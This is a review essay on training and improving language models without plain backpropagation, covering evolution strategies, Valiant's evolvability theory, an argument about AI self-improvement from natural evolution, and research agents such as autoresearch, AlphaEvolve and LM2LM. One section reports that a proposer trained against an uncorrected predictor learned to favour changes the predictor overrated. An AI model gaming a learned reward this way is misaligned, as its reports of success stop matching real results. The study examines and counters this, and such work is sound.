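| Llama-3.2-1B, ES | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 14.5 | 37.6 |

GRPO's results differed much more between the two teams than ES's did, so much of ES's original advantage probably came from GRPO runs that had gone badly. Abdi and colleagues mention differences in implementation, settings and evaluation as possible causes. On three other sets of maths problems, they found that the two methods scored within about four points of each other. ES may not be better than reinforcement learning, but it does work with 30 copies, which the dimension calculation does not explain.

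Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made much larger populations practical. Mutating a weight matrix normally takes one random number for every entry. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the mutation by multiplying a random column by a random row, which needs far fewer numbers and lets a graphics processor run many mutants at once. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that for a locally linear score this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance when the matrix is 4,096 entries wide.

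Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch, with weights stored as 8-bit integers. With 1,048,576 mutants per step, the model reached 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer of similar shape, trained by backpropagation with plain gradient descent and the same amount of data per step, reached a worse 3.58. Both are weak models, and the evolved one used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. A population of two mutants did far worse. The result shows that evolution strategies can use extra computation in place of extra data, but training from scratch needed large populations, whereas fine-tuning did not.

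### Low effective dimension

The usual explanation for the small populations is that most directions in weight space hardly affect the model's performance. For example, Salimans and colleagues point out that duplicating every input to a linear model doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder.

In the bowl example, suppose the loss curves in only r directions and is flat in the rest. Random movement along the flat directions doesn't change the loss, so the cosine that matters is the one within the r curved directions, given by the same formula with r in place of d. If r is 200, thirty probes give a cosine of 0.36. The cosine over all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model is still only about 0.00007, but it no longer limits progress.

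*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) quantifies how much slower optimisation is with random probing than with gradients. In the worst case, the slowdown is proportional to the number of parameters. If the curvature is concentrated in a few directions, it depends on the effective number of those directions instead. The paper assumes that fine-tuning has this property, because measuring it in a large model would take too much computation.

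Two papers give indirect evidence for this assumption. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) reports an experiment that trained only 200 numbers, which a fixed random map turned into changes to all the weights of the language model RoBERTa. This achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes most of the improvement in fine-tuning to a small number of directions.

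In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. For much of the training, all 30 mutants scored worse than their parent, even though the parent kept improving.

A weighted average of mutations can score higher than the parent even when every mutated copy scores lower. Suppose each mutation lowers the score by 5 points because the score curves downwards in many directions, and raises or lowers it by about 1 point because of the slope. Random mutations in so many dimensions have almost the same length, so every copy loses roughly the same 5 points to curvature. The copies score about 4 to 6 points below the parent, but their order still indicates which mutations pointed uphill. In the weighted average of 30 mutations, the uphill part remains and adds about 1 point. The sideways parts largely cancel,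 which reduces the loss from curvature to 5/30, or 0.17 points. The average therefore scores about 0.8 points higher than the parent.

Ordinary selection would have failed here, because all 30 mutants were worse than the parent. Dailey and colleagues also tried taking a small step towards only the best mutant, which made some progress, but less than using the average did. The method that works on language models is thus closer to a noisy estimate of the gradient than to selecting the fittest mutant. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, with small enough mutations, the expected ES update approaches the gradient as the number of weights grows. Their theorem concerns the average over all possible mutations, so it does not determine how many a search has to try.

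Binary rewards seemed to require a population of about 30, but that number may have no special significance. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the failure of smaller populations to score standardisation. With two mutants, standardised scores are always +1 and −1, however large the real difference. Turning standardisation off prevented runs with two mutants from collapsing. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that direct ES is "ineffective and unstable" on large language models because random directions are nearly at right angles to any useful one. It proposes searching a small space built from descent directions, which gives up much of the randomness.

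Low effective dimension also seems to depend on earlier training by gradient descent. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that pretraining lowers the number of dimensions that fine-tuning needs, and that larger models tend to need fewer. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that useful variants are common around the weights of large pretrained models. A follow-up, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), tried 300 random changes to each of 18 models, kept the 20 best on a selection set and tested those on separate questions. On school-level maths problems, it found improved variants of 12 models. Pretraining isn't always necessary. Dailey and colleagues trained a 60,000-weight image classifier from a random start with 16 mutants, though on the easy task of reading handwritten digits. So far, the language models improved by mutation with little compute had already been through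 compute-heavy training by gradient descent.

Moving so far in irrelevant directions may also damage other abilities. Dailey and colleagues estimate that their model moved about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit in the direction that improved its score. When Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, ES changed the weights about a thousand times more than GRPO did. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, fell by about 10% with ES but remained stable with GRPO. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes the explanation. In its experiments, the models largely kept their other abilities despite large movements, and it attributes the earlier losses to overfitting to small training sets. This is plausible because Abdi and colleagues used 200 examples per task.

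### What scores alone cannot find

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant considered what mutation and selection can find in a reasonable time, however cleverly the mutations are designed. He modelled an organism as a rule that responds to each situation with +1 or −1. Each situation has an ideal response, and the organism's performance is its average agreement with the ideal.

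In each generation, a mutation algorithm proposes a limited number of variants, and selection estimates their performance from a limited sample. Selection then picks a variant that is clearly better than the parent or, if there are none, one that is about as good. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any function in the class with numbers of generations, variants and samples that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem (such as n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ).

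The mutation algorithm can be any efficient program. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman notes in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) that the algorithm's only information about the target comes from selection. It does not receive the correct response for any particular case.

In 2008 Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable in this model if and only if a learner can learn it efficiently from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the learner chooses a function φ with values between −1 and 1 and receives an approximate average of φ(x)f(x), where f is the ideal function. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states both directions of this result as theorems.

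Simple rules of the form "respond when features 2, 5 and 9 are all present" are evolvable if all combinations of features are equally likely, according to *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025). Parity functions are not evolvable. A parity function returns one answer if a hidden subset of its n input bits contains an odd number of ones, and the other answer if the number is even. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that gets 24 of 25 hidden bits right scores no better than a coin toss. Only a perfect guess scores higher, so selection cannot favour guesses that are nearly right.

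More elaborate queries help only a little. For any query φ, at most 1/τ² parity functions can correlate with it by more than τ. Fifty input bits have about 10¹⁵ subsets. If answers are accurate to τ = 0.01, an uninformative answer excludes at most 10,000 of them, so the learner may need around a hundred billion queries. A learner that sees individual examples can solve the same problem easily. Each example gives one equation about the hidden subset, and about 60 examples are almost certain to determine it.

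Noisy gradient descent has a related limit. For the squared error between a prediction p(x) and the target f(x), the only part of the gradient that depends on the target is the average of f(x) times the derivative of p(x), which is a correlational query. For almost all hidden subsets this average is close to zero, so noise hides the differences between them. The limit depends on the noise, however. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent on single examples, with specially constructed networks and enough precision, can learn anything efficiently learnable.

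In Valiant's theory, ordinary noisy gradient descent and mutation can learn roughly the same things in polynomial time. The theory ignores a slowdown by a factor of d, even when d is a million, because the running time is still polynomial. In practice, that factor can decide whether a search is feasible.

### Where mutation has an advantage

Mutation is most useful where the gradient is missing or misleading. For example, a score might be 1 if a weight w is above zero and 0 otherwise. At w = −0.5 the slope is zero, so gradient descent does not change w. If mutations are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, 31% of the mutated copies land above zero, and at w = −0.4 the figure is 34%. The average score of the mutants therefore has a slope even though the original score does not. The number of test questions a model answers correctly also changes in steps.

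ES can also help when horizons are long. Many reinforcement-learning methods try random variations at every action, and Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in these methods' gradient estimates grows with the number of actions. ES varies the weights once per episode, so its noise does not grow with the number of actions. The same property helps with long training runs, in which an exploding meta-gradient can push the learning rate far from a good value. Salimans and colleagues use only the ranking of the scores, and a search that did the same would move towards a better, lower rate without taking such a huge step. Metz and colleagues used ES for the outer training of VeLO.

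Selecting for a higher score sometimes leads a search away from its goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with simulated robots in a maze. When selection favoured robots that finished close to the exit, the population got stuck in dead ends near it. Their alternative, novelty search, favoured robots that finished far from where earlier ones had, regardless of their distance from the exit. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for the search that rewarded closeness.

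Novelty search needs no derivative, but its advantage in the maze came from changing the score. Gradient descent on the distance to the exit would have got stuck in the same dead ends. The method also relied on a good description of behaviour, the robot's final position. This has only two coordinates, so a search for new positions eventually covers the maze, but a search for new text from a language model can keep turning up nonsense indefinitely.

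Mutation can also search over programs, for which no gradient exists. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used it in *AutoML-Zero* (2020) to search for entire learning algorithms. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and updated the memory using the right answer. The instructions were basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, and did not include derivatives. A program's score was its accuracy after learning a small task. In each round the search took a few programs at random, copied the highest-scoring one with a random edit and removed the oldest program from the population.

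Starting from empty programs, the search discovered two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. On small image-classification tasks, it then found several techniques that researchers already used, such as normalising gradients and averaging weights. This is direct evidence that a search can find better learners. The search was practical because the programs were short and the tasks tiny, so each trial took very little compute. The researchers had also chosen the instructions, the three-part structure and the tasks. The programs that mutation found still learned by calculating gradients. Later systems have a language model write the edits instead of drawing them at random.

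### The argument from natural evolution

Natural evolution is the largest case of mutation producing learners, and philosophers have used it to argue that artificial ones are within reach. David Chalmers, for example, reasoned in *The Singularity* (2010) that if an unintelligent process produced human intelligence, people should be able to produce artificial intelligence too. A stronger version holds that directed search will get there much sooner than evolution did. It needs four premises:

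1. Mutation and selection, without foresight, produced general learners.
2. Directed search gets more information from each trial than random mutation does.
3. Engineers can direct such a search at general learning ability.
4. The extra information makes up for the far smaller number of trials.

The first premise is true, but it does not show how likely the outcome was. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask how likely it was. Humans would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet even if evolution almost always failed to produce it elsewhere.

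The second premise holds for a network's weights if the score is smooth. But genes are closer to a training recipe than to weights, because they do not set the strength of each connection in a brain. An animal's learning over its lifetime is closer to the inner loop, which backpropagation speeds up. Speeding up the part that evolution did also requires direction in the outer loop, from meta-gradients or from a proposer that can predict which changes will help.

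The main objection to the fourth premise is the amount of computation required. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries performed about 10⁴¹ operations over a billion years. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Even if the direction provided by gradients reduced the computation by a factor of about 3 billion, a generous figure equal to the number of letters in the human genome, the search would still need roughly a hundred million times the computation of GPT-3. Newer models use far more than GPT-3 did, but nowhere near a hundred million times as much.

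This estimate could be much too high, since most of those nervous systems belonged to tiny worms and similar animals that were under little pressure to become intelligent. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment. The objection does not refute the argument, but it means that "sooner" depends on how much computation can be saved, which nobody has measured.

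The environment also matters because, for animals, it consists partly of other animals, which evolve too. When predators get better at hunting, their prey find it harder to survive, and as the prey improve, hunting becomes harder. A search on a fixed set of tasks has no such pressure once it has solved them. Engineers can make tasks harder as a learner improves, but the quality of the search then depends on the tasks they supply, as it did when Oh and colleagues discovered update rules.

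A further objection is that evolution has no fixed loss function. Reproductive success is relative. A gene for faster running spreads only while other animals are slower, and once they all carry it the advantage is gone. Intelligence is not the target either, since bacteria reproduce very successfully without it. Evolution therefore offers no score for general learning that engineers could copy and optimise more efficiently, so it does not support the third premise.

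Language models provide some support of a different kind. In-context learning emerged from training on a fixed prediction loss, although nobody made it the target. Gradient descent produced these learners with far less computation than Cotra's estimate for evolution, but people designed the training recipe and wrote most of the text. Its speed therefore depends heavily on knowledge already accumulated by people, who are themselves products of evolution, and a comparison between gradients and random mutation omits that contribution.

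## Language models as proposers of changes

A random edit to a computer program usually breaks it, which is one reason AutoML-Zero needed short programs and tiny tasks. A language model trained on machine learning papers and code can propose edits that are more likely to run and to help. In each cycle of the search, the model reads the current training program and the results so far and writes a change, and then a training run scores the changed program. The search keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise reverts it.

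As with mutation, a language model can propose any kind of change, such as a new type of layer or a different optimiser, but testing each proposal takes a training run. The model's knowledge saves compute only by raising the share of proposals that work. If one in a thousand works, each improvement takes a thousand runs on average, and if one in 35 works, it takes 35.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, an independent researcher who was one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a simple version of this cycle in March 2026 under the name autoresearch. It gives a coding agent one file to edit, about 630 lines of Python that define a small language model, its optimiser and its training loop. The agent may not change a second file, which prepares the data and computes the score. A third file contains Karpathy's instructions in plain English. Each training run lasts five minutes on one graphics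 processor (GPU), and the score is validation bits per byte.

The five-minute limit makes very different changes comparable. A larger model may learn more from each training step, but its steps take longer, so fewer fit into the run. A change that makes each step take 10% longer leaves time for 9% fewer steps, and it has to make up for that loss. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes nine agents that worked on the same kind of task and made seven accepted changes. Some fitted more steps into the five minutes, some gave the model more parameters per token and some improved the quality of each update. A lower score can therefore come from faster code as well as better learning, and faster code may help only on similar hardware.

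*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. The 20 changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. The counts are Karpathy's own. Seven hundred five-minute runs would take 58 hours on one GPU, so if the session did last two days, some runs must have been shorter or done in parallel.

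The speed-up is easier to check, because nanochat's *Leaderboard* documents it. Nanochat is Karpathy's open-source project for training small chatbots, and the leaderboard tracks how long eight GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a combination of 22 tests called CORE. On 9 March the record fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a reduction of 10.9%. Karpathy credits all the improvements in that update to a private version of autoresearch, which had worked on a 12-layer model, whereas the record-setting model has 24 layers.

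Most of the saving came from training on less text. Karpathy cut the number of training tokens per parameter by 8.4%, from 9.5 to 8.7. If the number of parameters stayed the same, faster processing accounts for only about 3%. The new recipe still scored higher on CORE, averaging 0.2690 over five runs compared with 0.2571 over seven runs of the old one, and its validation loss was slightly lower. Single runs of the old recipe ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, so one CORE result would not have meant much, but the new average is above all seven.

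Changes that a search found on a small model also worked on a larger one and on tests of a different kind. This is good evidence, though on a small scale, for the third premise, that a higher score reflects more capability outside the test. The changes transferred even though the search used short runs, which could have favoured changes that help only early in training, as short-horizon meta-gradients do.

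However, settings that work on a small model do not always transfer to a larger one. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that the number of tokens per update that suited the 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer model. Doubling it helped him shorten the training.

The leaderboard also shows how much an agent's results depend on what it may edit. On 3 March, six days before the autoresearch record, the time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, mainly because Karpathy switched to a set of training texts that another user had recommended. That one change by people saved more than twice as much time as the agent's 20 changes together. The agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made this change, because the data are in the file it may not edit.

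Many of the agent's changes were small. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces a chart of an earlier session, in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83, most of them adjustments to settings. A much larger share of changes succeeded in that session than in the 700 trials, perhaps because the easiest improvements come first. Some kept changes may also have scored better by luck, a problem that grows with the number of trials.

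As Kahn points out, the agent adjusted the training of a different model, much smaller and less sophisticated than its own. Nanochat now trains faster, but the agent did not improve itself, so the next session starts with the same model proposing changes unless someone supplies a better one.

### Comparison with classical search

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated search for models and settings that companies have used for years. He replied that the older search for network designs was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) explains that if agents only adjust numbers within a fixed architecture, they offer little that classical AutoML tools don't.

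In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this on Karpathy's task. They extracted 14 settings from his training file, including the number of layers and several learning rates, and chose a range for each. Classical methods searched these settings, while one of the agents could rewrite the whole file. Every method had 24 hours of GPU time, split into five-minute trials, and the team ran each method three times.

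Two of the classical methods are important here. TPE keeps one statistical model of the settings that have scored well and another of the rest, and it tries settings that are much more likely under the first. CMA-ES is an evolution strategy that also learns how large its mutations should be and which settings to change together. All the searches started from Karpathy's recipe, with a score of about 0.991 bits per byte:

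| Method | Best score, mean of three runs | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 3% |
| Random settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
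| Agent limited to the 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the classical methods but doesn't close it. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a tie, trailing TPE by 0.0002 when runs of the same method differed by ten times as much. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, clearly did worse, and the classical methods matched its result about four times as fast. These comparisons favour the language models because they leave out the time the models spent writing their proposals.

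The agent limited to the 14 settings did worse than random search. It rarely ran out of memory, but its average step from one trial to the next was about a seventh the size of TPE's, so it spent its 24 hours close to the starting recipe. Other methods that used a language model on the same 14 settings ran out of memory in about half of their trials, much as random search did. These models had the full record of earlier failures, but their general knowledge of machine learning did not make them good at keeping track of a particular search.

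Centaur, Ferreira and colleagues' combination of CMA-ES and a language model, gave the best results. CMA-ES proposes every trial, but in 30% of them the language model is given the proposal, the algorithm's internal state and the recent results, and may substitute its own proposal. CMA-ES then updates on the outcome either way. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed processing 61 sequences at a time, and the language model changed this to 64, which suits the hardware better. It also replaced attention over the full text with a short-range form that takes less computation.

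Centaur scored 0.9763 with Qwen3.5-27B and 0.9739 with Opus 4.6. But a version in which a 0.8-billion-parameter model made only 10% of the proposals reached 0.9744 over two runs, so much of the benefit did not depend on a strong model. Results worsened when the language model made a larger share of the proposals. With Qwen3.5-27B making 80% of them, the score worsened to 0.9902.

The experiment covered one task, and stronger language models have appeared since. The classical methods also searched only settings that a person had already written into the program. TPE can find a good value for a learning rate, but it can't add a component that nobody has listed. The agents in the study had no access to papers or the web, while Karpathy's did. In a second round of autoresearch, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related open-source project. He reported that the agent tuned settings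 and added new connections to the network, and that the time to beat GPT-2 fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. A settings search could not have added those connections, but the agent was using ideas that people had already tried elsewhere.

### Changes to the loss and to the machinery of training

A language model can also propose the loss function. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Chris Lu, Samuel Holt and colleagues had GPT-4 write short pieces of code, each a candidate loss for teaching a chatbot which of two answers people prefer. A search over loss functions needs a separate score, so the team fine-tuned a model with each candidate and measured the quality of the model's conversation on a benchmark. They reported the score back to GPT-4, which then wrote another candidate.

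The usual loss for this task, DPO, depends on a quantity ρ that measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. With a scaling constant β, the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−βρ)), which always falls as ρ rises. The loss that Lu and colleagues selected, DiscoPOP, mixes this with a second function, e^(−βρ), and lets ρ set the proportions:

DiscoPOP loss = (1 − s) × log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + s × e^(−βρ), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρ))

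This form uses the published settings, with β = 0.05. At ρ = −1, 0 and 1 the loss is 0.81, 0.85 and 0.88. If a model starts at zero, gradient descent therefore pushes it slightly towards the rejected answer, which is the opposite of the loss's purpose. At larger values of ρ the loss falls again, as expected. A person would be unlikely to write such a function on purpose, yet it did well on the benchmark and on other tasks, including summarising posts. Lu and colleagues used a model to find this loss, and nobody had fully explained why it works.

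AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies the same idea to larger programs and keeps a population of them instead of a single version. It gives Google's Gemini models some of the better programs with their scores, the models write modified versions, and it uses automatic tests to select which versions enter the population. One target was the code that divides up large matrix multiplications when Gemini is trained on Google's chips. AlphaEvolve made this operation 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took up only about a twentieth of that time.

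This is closer to self-improvement than autoresearch, since Gemini models sped up the training of Gemini models. But the change shortens training and doesn't improve the trained model, so any gain in capability has to come from how Google uses the time saved. A 1% saving is also too small to compound into much unless many more follow.

DeepMind tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time. Results got worse without the population of earlier programs, without detailed context in the prompt, and when only a small language model wrote the changes. So the search and the language model's ability both contributed, which fits the success of Centaur. DeepMind ran these tests on mathematical problems, not on the training code.

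### Training a model to make better proposals

In all these systems the proposer's weights stay fixed, and it learns from experiments only by reading about them in its prompt. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the proposer itself. Their method, LM2LM, uses reinforcement learning to make the proposer more likely to write changes that help.

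Each task consists of a small language model to train from scratch, a fixed amount of training and a reference recipe. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the task and the outcomes of some earlier experiments and proposes a change to the architecture, the loss or the optimiser. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, turns the proposal into code. After the training run, the proposal's gain is:

g = reference loss − achieved loss

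A positive g means that the change helped. The reinforcement learning works much like GRPO, with a group of proposals for each situation. The difficulty is the number of training runs. Lin and colleagues calculate that 100 updates, with 32 situations each and eight proposals per situation, would require 25,600 runs. One of their larger tasks uses a model with 486 million parameters, and each run takes about 45 GPU-hours. For that task, the total would be 1.15 million GPU-hours, at a cost of over $16 million.

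Predictions therefore replace most of the runs. GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, whose weights stay frozen, reads the results of 100 real experiments and estimates the gain of each new proposal without running it. The system divides each predicted gain by a measure of the task's typical variation and caps the result, so that a few extreme predictions can't dominate the training. It also gives a small bonus to ideas that are unusual within their group and penalises repeats.

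A proposer trained on predictions may learn to write whatever the predictor overrates. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues pause training three times, run some of the current proposals that the predictor rates highest, and add the true results to the records the predictor uses. These 100 extra runs bring the total to 200. By the end of training, the predictor has supplied rewards for about 24,600 proposals, more than 120 for every real run.

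### Results on held-out tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the trained proposer on ten tasks with model sizes or amounts of training that it had not seen. They presented each task with several different histories of earlier experiments, asked for four proposals each time and carried all of them out. The comparison included GPT-6 Sol as a proposer, with and without 300 experimental records in its prompt. The table covers ordinary language models, which predict text from left to right, with gains in thousandths of a bit per byte:

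| Proposer | Average gain | Best of four | Harmful proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 11.39 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records | 4.04 | 16.54 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | 6.15 | 11.27 | 29.6% |
| LM2LM | 17.06 | 23.40 | 39.2% |

LM2LM's average gain is about 1.3% of the reference loss. Simple imitation did not work. The average gain fell to −12.19 when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B to reproduce the 300 recorded proposals, and to −22.95 when they kept only the successful ones.

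The averages make LM2LM look more consistently better than it was. Against GPT-6 Sol with records, it had the higher average gain in only 51.7% of situations. The results for the four model families explain why:

| Model family | Situations | LM2LM | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol with 300 records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3 | 29 | 7.39 | 5.54 | −1.16 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 67.58 | 20.19 | 29.76 |
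| NanoChat | 17 | −1.89 | −1.40 | 0.74 |
| Marin | 2 | 15.15 | 5.85 | 16.56 |

The Qwen3 family accounts for about 90% of LM2LM's lead over GPT-6 Sol without records. Excluding Qwen3, LM2LM still has the highest average, but by 4.42 to 3.09. On NanoChat, the family based on Karpathy's project, LM2LM's proposals did harm on average, and GPT-6 Sol with records beat it in all 17 situations. No proposer gained much on NanoChat, which Lin and colleagues attribute to limited room for improvement. The size of a gain may therefore depend as much on the reference recipe as on the proposer.

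The 60 situations also come from only seven tasks, and all 17 NanoChat situations come from the same one, so the set provides less independent evidence than 60 unrelated situations would.

The advantage on Qwen3 does not depend on having seen that family. Lin and colleagues trained another proposer without any Qwen3 tasks or records, and it still gained 53.72 on average, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records from the other families. This is the study's best evidence that the proposer learned something general. However, the test is not entirely new, because the Qwen3 tasks use the same training texts and evaluation as the OLMo-3 tasks.

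LM2LM also did well on diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in several passes. Its average gain was 7.10 hundredths of a nat per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 1.98 for GPT-6 Sol and 4.94 for GPT-6 Sol with records. Only 7.6% of LM2LM's proposals were harmful, but GPT-6 Sol with records made no harmful proposals.

Lin and colleagues report a 33% saving in the cost of generating data, from $60,000 for the 300 records to $40,100 for LM2LM. Reinforcement learning cost another $16,100, which reduces the saving to about 6%. The 300 records did not improve GPT-6 Sol's average on ordinary language models, so the cheapest strong competitor there is GPT-6 Sol without records, which needs no experiments.

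### What happens when nobody corrects the predictor

To see whether the corrections mattered, Lin and colleagues trained another proposer with a predictor that kept its first 100 records throughout. They then ran proposals from various stages of training and checked how often the predictor had ranked pairs of them correctly. The uncorrected predictor's accuracy fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, below the 50% expected from guessing. By then, 55% of the proposals it was reinforcing were below average for their group.

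The proposals had changed while the predictor's weights stayed fixed. For example, none of the first 100 records included a change to the number of tokens per update on NanoChat. The predictor predicted a result between +0.7 and +1.25 for this change, on the scale used for rewards, but the real result was about −1.46. The proposer learned to suggest it more and more, until it appeared in 79% of the training proposals for NanoChat.

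In the corrected version, the first round of real runs included seven proposals with this change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor's estimate for the change then fell to −1.66, and the change dropped to 8% of proposals. Overall, the corrected predictor still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at step 128. That is moderately better than guessing, but reinforcement learning can make progress with noisy rewards if they are right more often than wrong.

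Part of the benefit could have come from having more records. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving the uncorrected predictor 100 additional random records at the start, for the same total of 200 runs. The proposer's average gain was 14.76, compared with 17.06 for LM2LM. In another variant, they made the three corrections on schedule but chose proposals at random instead of taking the top-rated ones, and the gain was 10.84.

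One misleading result caused much of the harm in that variant. A randomly selected change to how OLMo models combine information from nearby words happened to improve its training task by 1.43%. The predictor began to reward this change, which grew to 53% of the proposals on held-out OLMo tasks, where it made results worse on average. Lin and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated training runs, so the gap between 14.76 and 17.06 could be partly chance. The evidence that the uncorrected predictor collapsed is much stronger, because they also scored the same set of proposals with old and new records. At step 96, the old records gave 46% correct rankings and the new ones gave 61%.

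LM2LM bears directly on the fourth premise, because training made the proposer better at improving other models. But this was only partial self-improvement. The held-out models had between 115 and 486 million parameters, far fewer than the proposer's 27 billion, and the proposer never worked on its own training. It also relied on two OpenAI models, one to predict gains and one to write the code. People chose which parts of a recipe it could change, and the method that trained it stayed the same. The study measures single proposals, so it doesn't show how much faster a whole research project would go.

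### Editing weights directly

A proposer could skip the training run and change a finished model's weights directly. Each candidate would then need only an evaluation, so a search could try far more of them for the same money. Trying more candidates would also raise the risk of keeping some that scored well by chance.

The obstacle is that a language model has read little that would help it choose what to change. Papers and code discuss learning rates and layers at length, but they contain almost nothing about the right value for a particular weight among billions. Successful edits have relied on other information. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues measured which layers a model used to recall facts, then changed single facts, such as the city where the model places the Eiffel Tower. Changing one fact is much narrower than improving a general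 ability.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues came closer to that in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned copies of a model on different tasks, subtracted the original weights from those of each copy, and added the differences to the original model. The combined model could do several of the tasks, though usually not quite as well as the models fine-tuned for each. A language model could write the few lines of code that add the differences, but the differences themselves still came from training by gradient descent.

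## Training on examples and scores the model makes itself

Gradient descent needs examples, and a language model can write them itself. It can produce thousands of maths problems with solutions overnight, and its next version can train on them. But it is not obvious how the next version could learn anything from text the current one could already write.

### What a closed loop cannot add

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, state the objection exactly. Let X be whatever the model should learn about, such as which answers are correct, and let Zₜ be its weights after t rounds of training on its own output. The mutual information I(X; Zₜ) measures, in bits, how much the weights reveal about X. If the next round uses only text that the current model wrote, plus random numbers, then:

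I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. Suppose a question's correct answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the model is right with probability 80%. Its weights hold 0.28 bits of information about the correct answer, out of a possible 1. If the model wrote a million examples asserting its answer, a successor trained on them would still be right with probability 80%. If training flipped the answer 10% of the time, the probability would fall to 74% and the information to 0.17 bits.

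One reply is that most successful systems are not closed. When training also uses an outside signal S, such as the verdict of a program that checks answers, the limit becomes:

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The added term is the information in the signal that is not already in the weights, and it can be small. A verdict of right or wrong carries 0.72 bits on average if the model is right 20% of the time, but only about 0.00002 bits if it is right once in a million attempts, because nearly every verdict is then "wrong".

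Researchers often call such systems self-improving anyway. The definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) requires the loop to run without continuous human supervision but allows outside verifiers and even teacher models.

The other reply is that the inequality limits information, not performance. Suppose a model answers each question in a set correctly 40% of the time, and otherwise gives one of many wrong answers, each of them rare. A successor that always gave the model's most common answer would get every question right, with no new information about the questions.

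Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to standard information theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out two large primes from their product, so being given the primes would add nothing, but a real learner may be unable to find them and would benefit from being given them. Finzi and colleagues define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. A rough measure is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Computation alone can increase epiplexity, but the measure doesn't show whether the extra structure helps with a particular task.

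### Checking answers and voting on them

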